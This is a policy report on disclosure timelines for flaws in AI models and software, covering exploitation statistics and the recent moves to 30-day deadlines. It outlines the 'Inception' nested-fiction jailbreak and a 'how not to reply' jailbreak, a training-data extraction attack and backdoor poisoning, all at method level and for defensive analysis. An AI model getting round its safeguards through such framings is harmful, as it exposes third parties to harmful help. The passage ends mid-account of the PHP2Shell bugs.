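# Disclosure timelines for vulnerabilities in deployed AI models

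## Coordinated disclosure and the kinds of flaw found in AI models

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to the people who can fix it, then publishing it at an agreed time. Researchers and software companies have worked this way for decades, and they now try to do the same for AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers regularly find ways past a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help, and sometimes weaknesses in the model itself. As with any software bug, they must then decide whom to tell first and how long to keep quiet.

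The usual disclosure period for software was about 90 days, but it began to shrink in 2026. Whether a similar period suits AI depends a good deal on who holds the model. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is a file of learned parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and change. The developer of a hosted model can repair it for all users at once, but nobody can repair every copy of an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

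### The life of an ordinary software bug

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in a photo-decoding library that lets an attacker run code by means of a malformed picture. One company writes the library, and several phone makers build it into their devices. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, divides what should happen next into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

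The researcher (the "finder") reports the bug to the vendor, here the company that makes the library. An embargo then begins, during which everyone who knows of the bug keeps it secret. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against its other work and writes a patch, and the finder confirms that the patch works. On the agreed day, both publish advisories. Users, or their IT departments, then install the patch. The time between a fix's release and its installation is the patch gap, during which the bug is public and the device is still open to attack. The phone owners in this example wait longer, because each phone maker must first build the repaired library into its own update. Tim Willis of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software, calls the wait for that update the "upstream patch gap". In his team's work on chips and their drivers, this gap significantly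 lengthened the life of a flaw.

CERT/CC can act as a go-between, which helps most when a vendor does not answer or when many vendors share a bug. It has done this since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Its staff check each report and turn down some valid ones because they are minor or because CERT/CC lacks the time. If CERT/CC takes the case, it contacts the vendor and plans to publish, typically 45 days after first attempting contact. It helps to develop and test the patch and, where possible, gets it privately to the phone makers before the bug is public. CERT/CC or the vendor also gives the bug a number in the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the standard catalogue of software flaws), so that defenders can be sure they are discussing the same bug. The vendor and reporter see a draft of the advisory a week or two before the publication date.

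The disclosure deadline still applies if the vendor does not respond. CERT/CC tries to warn the phone makers itself, sends the vendor a reminder, and then publishes. The reporter still owns the information and may publish it at any time, so the embargo lasts only as long as everyone covered by it agrees to keep it.

### The bargain behind a deadline

Secrecy gives the vendor time to write a fix before attackers learn of the bug, and a deadline keeps the vendor from wasting that time. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication for 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC argues that a shorter period would not produce faster fixes, because 45 days is already hard for a large organisation, and that open-ended silence drives frustrated finders to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. Publication can come earlier if there is evidence of attacks,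 or later if the repair requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. Retraining a large AI model looks more like such a repair than like an ordinary patch.

This bargain grew out of a dispute between researchers and vendors. In the 1990s many researchers practised "full disclosure": they posted every detail of a bug, sometimes with working attack code, to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, on the theory that embarrassment would make vendors fix it. Vendors wanted finders to report bugs to them first and wait before publishing, an arrangement that became known as "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC (2000) announced its 45-day rule on Bugtraq, whose readers were the least inclined to wait. The word "responsible" suggested that any finder who published early was irresponsible, even if the vendor had been slow to act. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated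 vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* gives a milder reason for preferring "coordinated", which is that a disclosure involves at least two parties with different interests who have to work together.

Project Zero, which Google founded in 2014, made the 90-day deadline widely known in the field. Since 2021 it has followed a rule called "90+30". The vendor has 90 days to fix the bug, and if it does, users get another 30 days to install the fix before Project Zero publishes the details. In July 2025 Willis announced a trial in which Project Zero also names the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of each report. It withholds the technical details, so the phone makers in the example would learn that a fix was due without attackers learning where to look.

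### Four kinds of flaw in an AI model

Applying any of this to AI requires knowing which part of the system is at fault. The system includes the model's weights and the serving software, which consists of ordinary programs that load and run the weights. The developer of a hosted model usually adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous.

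A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. In one jailbreak, which its finder named "Inception", the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene inside it, where the safeguards supposedly do not apply.

Other weaknesses are in the weights even though nobody planted them. In the "divergence attack" on ChatGPT, for example, a certain kind of prompt made the model repeat passages of training data it had memorised. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reports that the researchers who found the flaw told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing.

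With a backdoor, by contrast, someone deliberately tampers with a model's training so that it misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that mislabels any picture containing the trigger. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues report in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) that a few poisoned training documents are often enough to create a backdoor, and that an attacker can disguise them.

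The most familiar flaws are bugs in serving software. Some model files use a storage format that can contain program code, so loading one can run an attacker's code on the machine.

| Flaw | Who can fix it | Reach of the fix: hosted model | Reach of the fix: open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The developer, with a classifier or further training | Every user, though variants may still work | Only copies whose holders accept the new version and leave its safeguards in place |
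| Unplanted weakness in the weights | The developer, by retraining; on a server it can also block known triggers | Every user | Only new downloads; old copies and models built from them keep the weakness |
| Planted backdoor | Whoever publishes the weights, by replacing them with clean ones | Every user, once the developer swaps the weights | Only people who fetch the replacement |
| Bug in serving software | The maintainers of that software | Every user, once the operator installs the patch | Each person who runs the model must install the patch; the weights stay as they are |

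Model weights are hard to repair. Zingg and colleagues judge that cheap methods, such as a little extra safety training or making a model "unlearn" something, are not robust, and that a robust repair would probably require retraining the model at great expense. A developer also cannot make people run an output filter on their own computers.

The table also does not show who wants the fix, which differs by type of flaw. A person who runs a backdoored model, or a buggy program for loading one, is at risk and so has a strong reason to update. A jailbreak endangers third parties instead. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not install a better safeguard and can easily remove the existing one. Publication therefore helps the first group as it helps phone owners, but does much less for the potential victims of a jailbroken open-weight model.

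### Why jailbreaks fit the software pattern badly

The photo library either runs the attacker's code or does not, whereas a model's answers vary and everyone expects some to be wrong. Cattell and colleagues compare this to a spam filter, where a report of one missed message does little good but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is useful. The line between an accident and a flaw lies somewhere between these two cases, and a finder needs statistics rather than a single screenshot to show which side a problem falls on. With hosted models, evidence can also be lost, because users cannot see when the developer changes the version and nobody outside can reproduce the problem after a repair.

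It is also hard to say when a flaw in an AI model has been fixed. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that attacks on AI work through the input to each query, and that there can be dozens or even hundreds of ways to change that input harmfully. A developer who blocks one wording may leave similar ones open. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, had warned in an earlier analysis that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly, while costing money or reducing performance. An embargo that ends "when the fix is ready" therefore has no obvious end, since a vendor can truthfully report a fix while the technique still works in another form.

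Disclosure also depends on how many vendors must be told. CERT/CC's advisory *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers Inception and a second jailbreak, in which the user asks the model how it should *not* reply to a request. According to the advisory, Inception worked on the services of eight companies and the second technique on seven, with almost the same wording each time. CERT/CC told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first five therefore had 50 days to respond, while X had 17 for the same flaw. Unlike the photo library's author, who could write one patch for all the phone makers, each company had to devise its own fix, and the first to disclose the flaw would have exposed the rest.

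Many finders never report a flaw to a second vendor. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that organisations receiving reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to notify each company separately. Lauren McIlvenny, of the institute that houses CERT/CC, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (2026) that someone who spots a problem in one model is not checking whether others share it. Reports filed through the FLARE-AI reporting system, which she advised on, can now go to CERT/CC, whose staff can check other models for the same problem.

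Vendors also dispute whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. DeepSeek told CERT/CC that Inception was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its architecture, so the advisory lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by a technique that worked on its service. OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to security bugs in its own products but excludes jailbreaks from that policy and directs finders to report them separately. NVIDIA, which has made the argument at most length, compares a jailbroken model to a database that executes a malicious query. Both are working as designed, it argues, and the fault lies with the application that passed on the query or failed to catch the prompt. On this view, a CVE number for the model would only record that all models are open to such attacks. NVIDIA makes one exception, for planted backdoors, because a poisoned weight file is a distinct object that people can track.

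That rule is reasonable for a catalogue of software bugs. It also works for deciding who should act when a model is hosted, because the developer runs the application and can add the missing check. It doesn't work when the attacker has downloaded the weights, because the attacker then writes the application.

### "Flaw" in place of "vulnerability"

The dispute is partly about what counts as a vulnerability. Under the CVE programme's definition, a weakness is a vulnerability if exploiting it harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot can explain how to build a weapon without leaking private data, altering files or going offline. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose the word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. They also propose a procedure for disclosing flaws, called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure.

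The vendor states the intent and scope in an extended model card, the document that describes a model to its users. The intent is what the system is for, with figures where possible. For example, the vendor of a malware detector might promise a false-positive rate of 0.001. The scope is mainly a list of known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within a year. The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another, which the CVE definition does not allow for.

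A finder submits a set of prompts and the outputs that the model should not have produced, and argues that they breach the card. The vendor checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether the matter is in scope. It may also reject the report if the samples are unrepresentative. A finder whose report is rejected can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data from the vendor before it rules. In ordinary software disclosure, the finder could only go public. Samples from accepted reports go into an automatic test for later versions, since a solved problem can return. Cattell and colleagues planned a first trial, with real vendors and a panel, for the DEF CON 32 hacker conference in 2024.

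The obvious weakness is that the vendor sets the standard for what counts as a flaw. One sample scope statement in the proposal, for a language model with no protections, excludes reports of prompt injection, the smuggling of instructions into a model's input. A vendor could exclude jailbreaks in a similar way. A "common use" clause partly addresses this by bringing a purpose into scope when enough people use the model for it, even if the vendor did not intend that use. Cattell and colleagues do not specify the threshold. Longpre and colleagues have since broadened the definition of a flaw to anything that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under this definition, a vendor cannot rule out a flaw just by leaving a promise out of its model card, although it can still dispute what its implicit policy was.

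Coordinated Flaw Disclosure changes who decides what counts as a flaw but not the length of the embargo, and it cites the 90 days of the ChatGPT case as standard practice. Bieringer and colleagues doubt that a separate deadline for each flaw makes sense when there may be no fix to wait for. They instead propose "disclosure datasets", in which organisations collect harmful prompts and share them in batches, and every developer hardens its next version against the whole batch. The interval between batches would then serve as the deadline, and a prompt found just after one batch went out would wait longest to be shared.

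## How soon attackers exploit a published flaw

How long an embargo should last depends partly on what attackers do when it ends. Several companies now measure this for ordinary software. If attackers exploit a published flaw, they usually start within a week, while organisations typically take about three months to install the fix. Both figures need qualifying because the companies start counting from different events and leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to exploit.

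The usual measure is time to exploit, the number of days between a starting event and the first known attack. The starting event may be the release of a patch, the publication of the flaw, or the release of exploit code (a working demonstration of the attack) that anyone can copy. These can be weeks apart, so two companies could report different numbers for the same attacks. If the attack comes before the starting event, the number is negative. A flaw is called a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch existed, and an n-day if they first used it afterwards.

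### Counting from the patch

The longest series comes from Google, whose Mandiant division investigates break-ins for clients. It tracks the mean time to exploit, counted from the release of the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives 63 days for 2018, −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and 5 days for 2023. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the latest figure means exploitation routinely happens before there is a patch.

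For 2023, Mandiant analysed 138 exploited flaws, of which 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that some of the dates behind the averages are estimates, because the date of a first attack often stays secret or is known only to the month or quarter. The true first attack may well be earlier than the recorded one, since an attack that nobody noticed can't be counted.

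The mean combines how long attackers used zero-days before a patch with how quickly they exploited flaws that already had one, so it does not show that attackers became 70 days faster at exploiting published flaws. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The mean first fell below zero in 2024, the year with the fewest, so a growing number of zero-days cannot explain that drop. Attackers may have exploited patched flaws sooner, or used zero-days for longer before anyone noticed, but it is impossible to tell which from the mean alone.

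### Counting from publication

Rapid7, a security company, tracked 43 high- and critical-severity flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation. Attackers could exploit 34 of the 43 flaws without logging in or needing any action by a user.

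Rapid7's average and its 71% fit together only under certain conditions. If the other 29% of attacks took at least eight days, they alone add more than two days to the average, and the rest must then have come within about a day of publication. Either most attacks were almost immediate, or some preceded publication and pulled the average down. (It is also possible that "average" here means the median.)

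CrowdSec collects reports from 500,000 servers that run its free attack-detection program. Its *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers tried to exploit between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers tried 36% of them within a day of publication, 63% within a week, and 85% within a month. The one-week share is somewhat below Rapid7's figure. The sample includes only flaws that attackers can reach on internet-facing servers, so it probably leaves out a bug triggered by a malformed picture on a phone. CrowdSec also counts attempts whether or not they succeeded.

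CrowdStrike, another security company, reports a much higher share. In 88% of the intrusions it recorded in the first half of 2026, attackers broke in within 48 hours of disclosure, according to *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (Coker, 2026). For example, two China-linked groups were exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web framework, within a day of its disclosure in December 2025, even though the framework's maintainers released patches when they disclosed it. CrowdStrike's cases are more recent than most of CrowdSec's and come from break-ins its own analysts observed, which may explain part of the difference.

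### Counting from public exploit code

The shortest times are measured from when somebody posts a working exploit. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that attackers exploited 91% of flaws with public exploit code within 48 hours, and in the fastest case after 35 minutes. According to *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026), the 91% is a share of the exploited flaws that CrowdStrike observed and that had public code. It excludes flaws with public code that nobody attacked, so it does not show that nearly every posted exploit leads to an attack.

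Attackers can quickly adapt code that others publish. With a minor change, they turned a tool released to help defenders detect a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing websites, into an attack tool. A Belarus-linked group adapted a public Linux exploit and used it on a Ukrainian government body within a day of the exploit's publication. Team Cymru's *ToolShell, SharePoint, and the Death of the Patch Window* reports an average delay of about three hours between the publication of exploit code and attacks, with some attacks beginning before the code appeared.

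The date when usable code became public is not always clear, though. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) describes how VulnCheck, a company that catalogues exploits, reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and related write-ups between January and mid-August 2026. Its staff rejected GitHub repositories most often because they contained no exploit code, and AI-written fakes are now common for well-known flaws. A company that starts counting when a fake appears will overestimate how long attackers took to exploit the flaw.

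| Data | Counted from | Exploited flaws in sample | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | Patch | 138 | Mean of 5 days | Help Net Security |
| Google, 2025 | Patch | Number not given | Estimated mean of −7 days | Help Net Security |
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | Publication | 43, all high or critical severity | Average of 3 days; 71% within a week | Pogorelec |
| CrowdSec, late 2024 to mid-2026 | Publication | 332, all reachable from the internet | 36% within a day; 63% within a week; 85% within 30 days | CrowdSec |
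| CrowdStrike, first half of 2026 | Publication | Number not given | 88% within 48 hours | Coker |
| CrowdStrike, November 2026 | Public exploit code | Number not given | 91% within 48 hours | Lagonsin |
| Team Cymru | Public exploit code | Number not given | Average of about 3 hours | Team Cymru |

### How a few early attacks make the mean negative

Google's −7 days is probably the easiest of these numbers to misread. Consider ten exploited flaws with these times to exploit, in days:

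−64, −42, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13

The first two values come from real cases, and the other eight are invented. The −64 is an estimate for a cPanel flaw, and the −42 is for a flaw that CrowdSec saw attackers using 42 days before the security firm watchTowr published its research. The ten values add up to −70, so the mean is −7 days. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, is 2.5 days. The eight attacks that came after disclosure have a mean of 4.5 days.

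Disclosure did not cause the two early attacks, because the attackers already knew about the flaws. A longer embargo would only have left the victims uninformed for longer. If both flaws had become public 20 days sooner and nothing else had changed, the mean time from disclosure to attack would have risen from −7 to −3 days. Attackers would appear to have slowed down, even though they had attacked on the same dates.

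Google's own sample may be skewed the opposite way. In 2023, 97 of the 138 flaws were zero-days. If Google entered each of them as a negative number, as its definition suggests, the median that year was below zero, and slow attacks on patched flaws pulled the mean up to 5 days. A mean can therefore be higher or lower than the delay for a typical flaw. A finder would learn more from the share of flaws that attackers exploited before the patch and the median delay for the others.

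### First attacks and mass attacks

Time to exploit also covers only the period before the first attack, which may affect just a few victims. Much can happen after that, as it did in the cPanel case.

cPanel's developer published an advisory on 28 April 2026 and released updates within hours. Someone may have been exploiting the flaw since 23 February, a date that Rapid7 describes as speculation. That would be 64 days before disclosure. A finder had apparently reported the flaw about two weeks before the advisory, and the company's first answer was that nothing was wrong, according to a source in Help Net Security's *cPanel zero-day exploited for months before patch release (CVE-2026-41940)*. cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* states that updates were ready about 28 hours after the company confirmed a reproducible report. If both accounts are right, most of those two weeks went on accepting that the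 flaw was real.

After the advisory, watchTowr published a technical analysis with exploit code. Monitoring found 146 cPanel servers taking part in malicious activity on 30 April and 15,448 on 1 May, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). A time-to-exploit table would list this flaw only as −64 days, but the mass attack came three days after publication. Secrecy had not protected the first victims, and the release of exploit code probably put many more people at risk.

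Exploitation of React2Shell spread more slowly than the first-day attacks would suggest. CrowdSec counted 887 attacking IP addresses in the first four days, then more than 308,000 between 9 December and the end of May. The busiest day was eight days after publication. Someone who patched on the fourth day still avoided nearly all of the eventual attackers. The time until mass exploitation may matter more for a disclosure rule than the time until the first attack, but the published series mostly measure the latter.

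### Most flaws are never exploited

All of these times describe flaws that attackers did use, and such flaws are unusual. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431. CrowdSec's 36% is therefore the share of exploited flaws that attackers used within a day, not the chance that they will use a newly published flaw that soon. Applying that share to Google's rate suggests that attackers use roughly one flaw in 1,200 within a day, but the two samples differ too much for this to be more than an illustration.

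That average understates the risk from a serious flaw. Some open-source projects assign CVE numbers automatically, which inflates the total. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, notes that about 5,000 of the entries from January to August mention the Linux kernel, and that Google saw none of these exploited as a zero-day. Attackers are much more interested in a flaw that lets a stranger take over an internet-facing server than in the typical CVE entry.

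Recent figures also tend to overstate how quickly attackers exploit new flaws, because the slower attacks have not happened yet. If a flaw is published in August 2026 and first attacked in 2027, that attack is missing from every statistic compiled in 2026.

### What AI has changed so far

Google recorded more exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 (141) than in all of 2025 (127). Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that the monthly average rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while zero-days rose only from 8 to 11. By subtraction, exploited n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7. N-days matter most for disclosure because attackers could have learned of them from the patch or the advisory.

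Google suggests that language models may be one reason for the rise, because an attacker can have one compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the patch fixed and write an exploit for machines that do not have the patch yet. Another explanation for at least part of the rise is that attackers had more flaws to choose from. Monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

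Other evidence suggests that AI is not yet behind most attacks. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reporting it tracked. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, describes this as 8% of tracked incidents, but one attack can produce many reports or none. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Pogorelec that people confuse the real boom in AI-driven discovery with an increase in exploitation that "hasn't materialized". The 8% could be too low, because an attacker who used AI to write an exploit may leave no sign of it on the victim's machine.

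AI also came too late to explain most of the fall in Google's series, which had already dropped from 63 days to 5 by 2023. Kutscher writes that Google does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. CrowdStrike likewise says the pattern of rapid attacks it reports began before the most capable models were used in vulnerability research, though it expects those models to shorten the delay further.

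AI already affects which flaws become public. Of the flaws that Google judged were probably found by AI, half allow an attacker to run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. An AI research agent found one of them in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups joined within a week. Attackers still rarely exploit flaws found by AI. CrowdSec cites a check by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, which found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws in a sample of AI discoveries. This rate of 1.3% is several times the rate Google reports for all flaws, which might be expected if AI finds more serious ones.

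### Who produces the figures

Almost all of these numbers come from companies that sell protection against attacks. Each company mainly sees data from its own customers or sensors, and each benefits when customers feel hurried. Team Cymru, for instance, follows its analysis with the advice to "Patch Now". This makes differences between companies hard to interpret, especially where they give no sample size. The numbers could still be right, and some of the same companies also publish less alarming findings, such as Rapid7's 8%.

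Trends within one company's data can mislead too. CrowdSec reports that, of the newly announced flaws it tracks, the share exploited within 90 days rose from 8% in late 2024 to 67% in the second quarter of 2026. But VulnCheck noted that CrowdSec had "scaled significantly in 2025" as a source of exploitation reports. Better coverage or a better choice of which flaws to track would raise the share even if attackers had not changed their behavior.

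### How long users take to patch

Users patch flaws much more slowly than attackers exploit them. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws known to have been exploited and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The February 2026 data came from Bitsight, which rates organisations' security, and covered flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Moody's warns that both attack and repair times may have changed since.

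By CrowdSec's count, 85% of the flaws that attackers are seen exploiting are first exploited within 30 days. Well over half of the affected systems are still unpatched at that point. The two measures are not directly comparable, because time to exploit records the first attack on anyone, whereas Moody's median describes repair across many organisations. An organisation that patches on day 87 has been exposed for most of that time but may not have been attacked. Some of the delay may also be sensible, if staff patch internet-facing machines first and isolated ones later.

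Organisations typically take three months to install a patch, but under enough pressure the patch gap can evidently be much shorter. cPanel reported in a later update to its notice that over 98% of servers worldwide were running a repaired version. Hosting companies had a strong reason to hurry, and one of them, KnownHost, blocked access to the login pages across its network before installing the updates.

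Some policy-makers and research teams have responded to faster attacks by shortening the time allowed for a fix, but a shorter deadline doesn't reduce the months users take to install the fix. When most users patch late, attackers can keep using exploit code published on the day of the patch for a long time.

### AI serving software

Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Of the 2026 flaws, 212 were in serving software such as vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM. Nearly a quarter of those involved either interfaces that required no login or a weakness that lets an outsider make the server send requests. Another 782 were in tools for building and connecting AI agents, such as Langflow and Flowise, where an attacker may be able to run code by supplying a specially made workflow file.

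Google has confirmed attacks on only a handful of these flaws. Mascellino adds that Google has not yet seen a zero-day exploited in AI infrastructure, so every confirmed attack in its data came after a patch or an advisory, and none would have the negative delay that dominates the general series. Attackers may have learned of these flaws from their publication, unlike in the cPanel case. There are too few attacks to calculate a reliable average delay, and Google may have missed earlier ones because the software is new and few companies watch it closely.

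Until a larger sample exists, the general figures are the best guide. A Langflow or Ollama server open to the internet resembles the machines in CrowdSec's data, so its owner should expect any attack to begin within days. A copy running on a laptop with no outside access is in much less danger.

### No such series exists for jailbreaks

Nobody publishes comparable figures for the number of days between a jailbreak technique's publication and its first harmful use. The software figures depend on the shared CVE catalogue, and most jailbreaks have no CVE number. Markovic reports that cloud providers often repair even ordinary bugs found by AI without requesting a number, so the catalogue already under-represents hosted services. The first misuse of a jailbreak is also hard for outsiders to see. Evidence of misuse of a hosted model is in the developer's private logs, and an open-weight model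 running on the attacker's own computer may leave no log that anyone else can read.

For AI models, the most relevant software figures are probably those that measure the time from the release of exploit code to its use in attacks. An attacker who has only a patch or an advisory can learn where the flaw is, but still has to build the exploit and find vulnerable machines. Anyone with an account can paste in a published jailbreak prompt, so the delay could be minutes if the developer has not already blocked it. A general description of the method that omits the working prompt is closer to a software advisory. How much time the developer gains from the omission depends on how easily a reader, or a reader's AI model, can reconstruct the prompt.

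## Why software disclosure deadlines are falling from 90 days to 30

In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, announced three days apart that they would shorten the 90 days they had given software makers before publishing a bug. Anthropic will move to 30 days for serious bugs in January 2027, and Project Zero will move to 30 days for all bugs a year later. Both give AI as the reason, but they disagree about whether minor bugs should get more time and how much to publish once a patch is out.

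### Project Zero's single deadline

Under Project Zero's new "Full X" rule, the team publishes the details of each bug X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is 90 from 13 November 2026, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). If attackers are already using the bug, Google's general disclosure policy applies instead. If someone else has published the details, Project Zero may publish them too. A vendor can also ask for earlier publication. The team may still make a rare exception for hardware, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

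Under the old "90+30" rule, the disclosure date depended on whether the vendor had fixed the bug, and the two sides often exchanged several messages before they agreed on that. Agreement was hardest for code that outsiders cannot see, and it is getting harder because some vendors now temporarily switch off the affected feature instead of patching it. Project Zero finds several bugs a week in products where it once found a few a year, and Silvanovich writes that case-by-case agreement is becoming unmanageable. The team will still record whether a bug is fixed, but this will no longer affect the date, so both sides can automate the process.

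### Anthropic's two deadlines

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers bugs that Claude finds in other people's software. For reports made from 1 January 2027, it sets a deadline of 30 days for high- and critical-severity bugs and 45 days for the rest. If a patch comes out sooner, Anthropic shares some details then, but it generally waits another 30 days, down from 45, before publishing the full technical account.

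Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows more negotiation than Project Zero's. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. For a bug that attackers are already exploiting, the deadline is seven days, with a possible seven more. If a maintainer (someone who looks after an open-source project) does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It will also agree on a longer schedule when a fix is unusually hard, for example because it affects critical infrastructure or requires changing a technical standard. The new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed.

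These dates are targets, and Anthropic has missed some of its old ones. It acknowledged in its announcement that some serious bugs it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

The table shows when the public would get details of a serious bug under each rule, counting from the report and assuming no exception applies.

| Rule | Patch on day 20 | Patch on day 50 | No patch |
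|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 90+30 | Day 50 | Day 80 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, Full 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, Full 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, Full 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, high or critical | Some details on day 20, full details on day 50 | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension | Day 30 |

Full 90, the first stage of Full X, keeps some bugs secret for longer than the old rule did. If a vendor patches on day 20, users have 70 days to install the fix instead of 30. Full 90 brings publication forward only when the vendor takes more than 60 days to patch. Project Zero has dropped the fixed wait after a patch, but a vendor can still give users time to update by patching early. Under Full 30, patching early will give them little extra time.

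### Why both organisations blame AI

Anthropic argues that the 90-day norm assumed a bug would probably stay private for months. It says independent finders now reach the same bug more often, though its announcement gives no rate. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an example from Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. In April 2026 he reported that an online shop let anyone check out for zero dollars, and the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Anand asks how many others found the flaw and kept quiet. A checkout error may be unusually easy to find, so his experience is weak evidence about subtler bugs.

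The second claim is that attackers can now quickly work out a bug from its patch. Anand compared React's source code before and after a set of security patches and, with a language model's help, had a working exploit in 30 minutes. He says this used to take experienced people days. Silvanovich concludes that it is a "reasonable, though imperfect" assumption that attacks begin as soon as a patch is released, and that waiting to publish details after a patch creates a false sense of secrecy. Most such exploits would probably take longer than 30 minutes, since React's code is public and Anand has worked in security for more than a decade.

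Rediscovery and quick exploitation make a long embargo more dangerous, but they don't help a vendor meet a shorter one. Anthropic answers that models can also help write fixes. That is plausible for an isolated coding mistake, but the PHP bugs described below show that much of the work can be something other than writing the fix.

### Dirty Frag: a five-day embargo that lasted hours

In late April 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two flaws in the Linux kernel, known together as Dirty Frag. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*, the flaws allowed someone with an ordinary account to take full control of a machine running any major Linux distribution. On 7 May, Kim sent the details to a private mailing list where the distributions coordinate fixes, and they agreed on a five-day embargo.

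Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that an unrelated third party published details and an exploit for one of the flaws that same day. The distributions then agreed that Kim should publish everything. None of the distributions had a patch ready, according to The Decoder, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

The Decoder attributes the early publication to independent discovery. It may instead have stemmed from the patches Kim sent to the kernel's public networking list when he made his report, which anyone could have read for a week before the embargo began. Either way, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would have made no difference, because the embargo was only five days long.

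### PHP2Shell: 71 days from report to patch

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In one of the two bugs known as PHP2Shell, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data that PHP later treated as valid. This could let an outsider run code on the server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces a PHP bug to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs of it but nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, creating a new way to crash servers or forcing changes to many extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stalled for months. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the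 same root cause. The fix then became the Foundation's top security priority.

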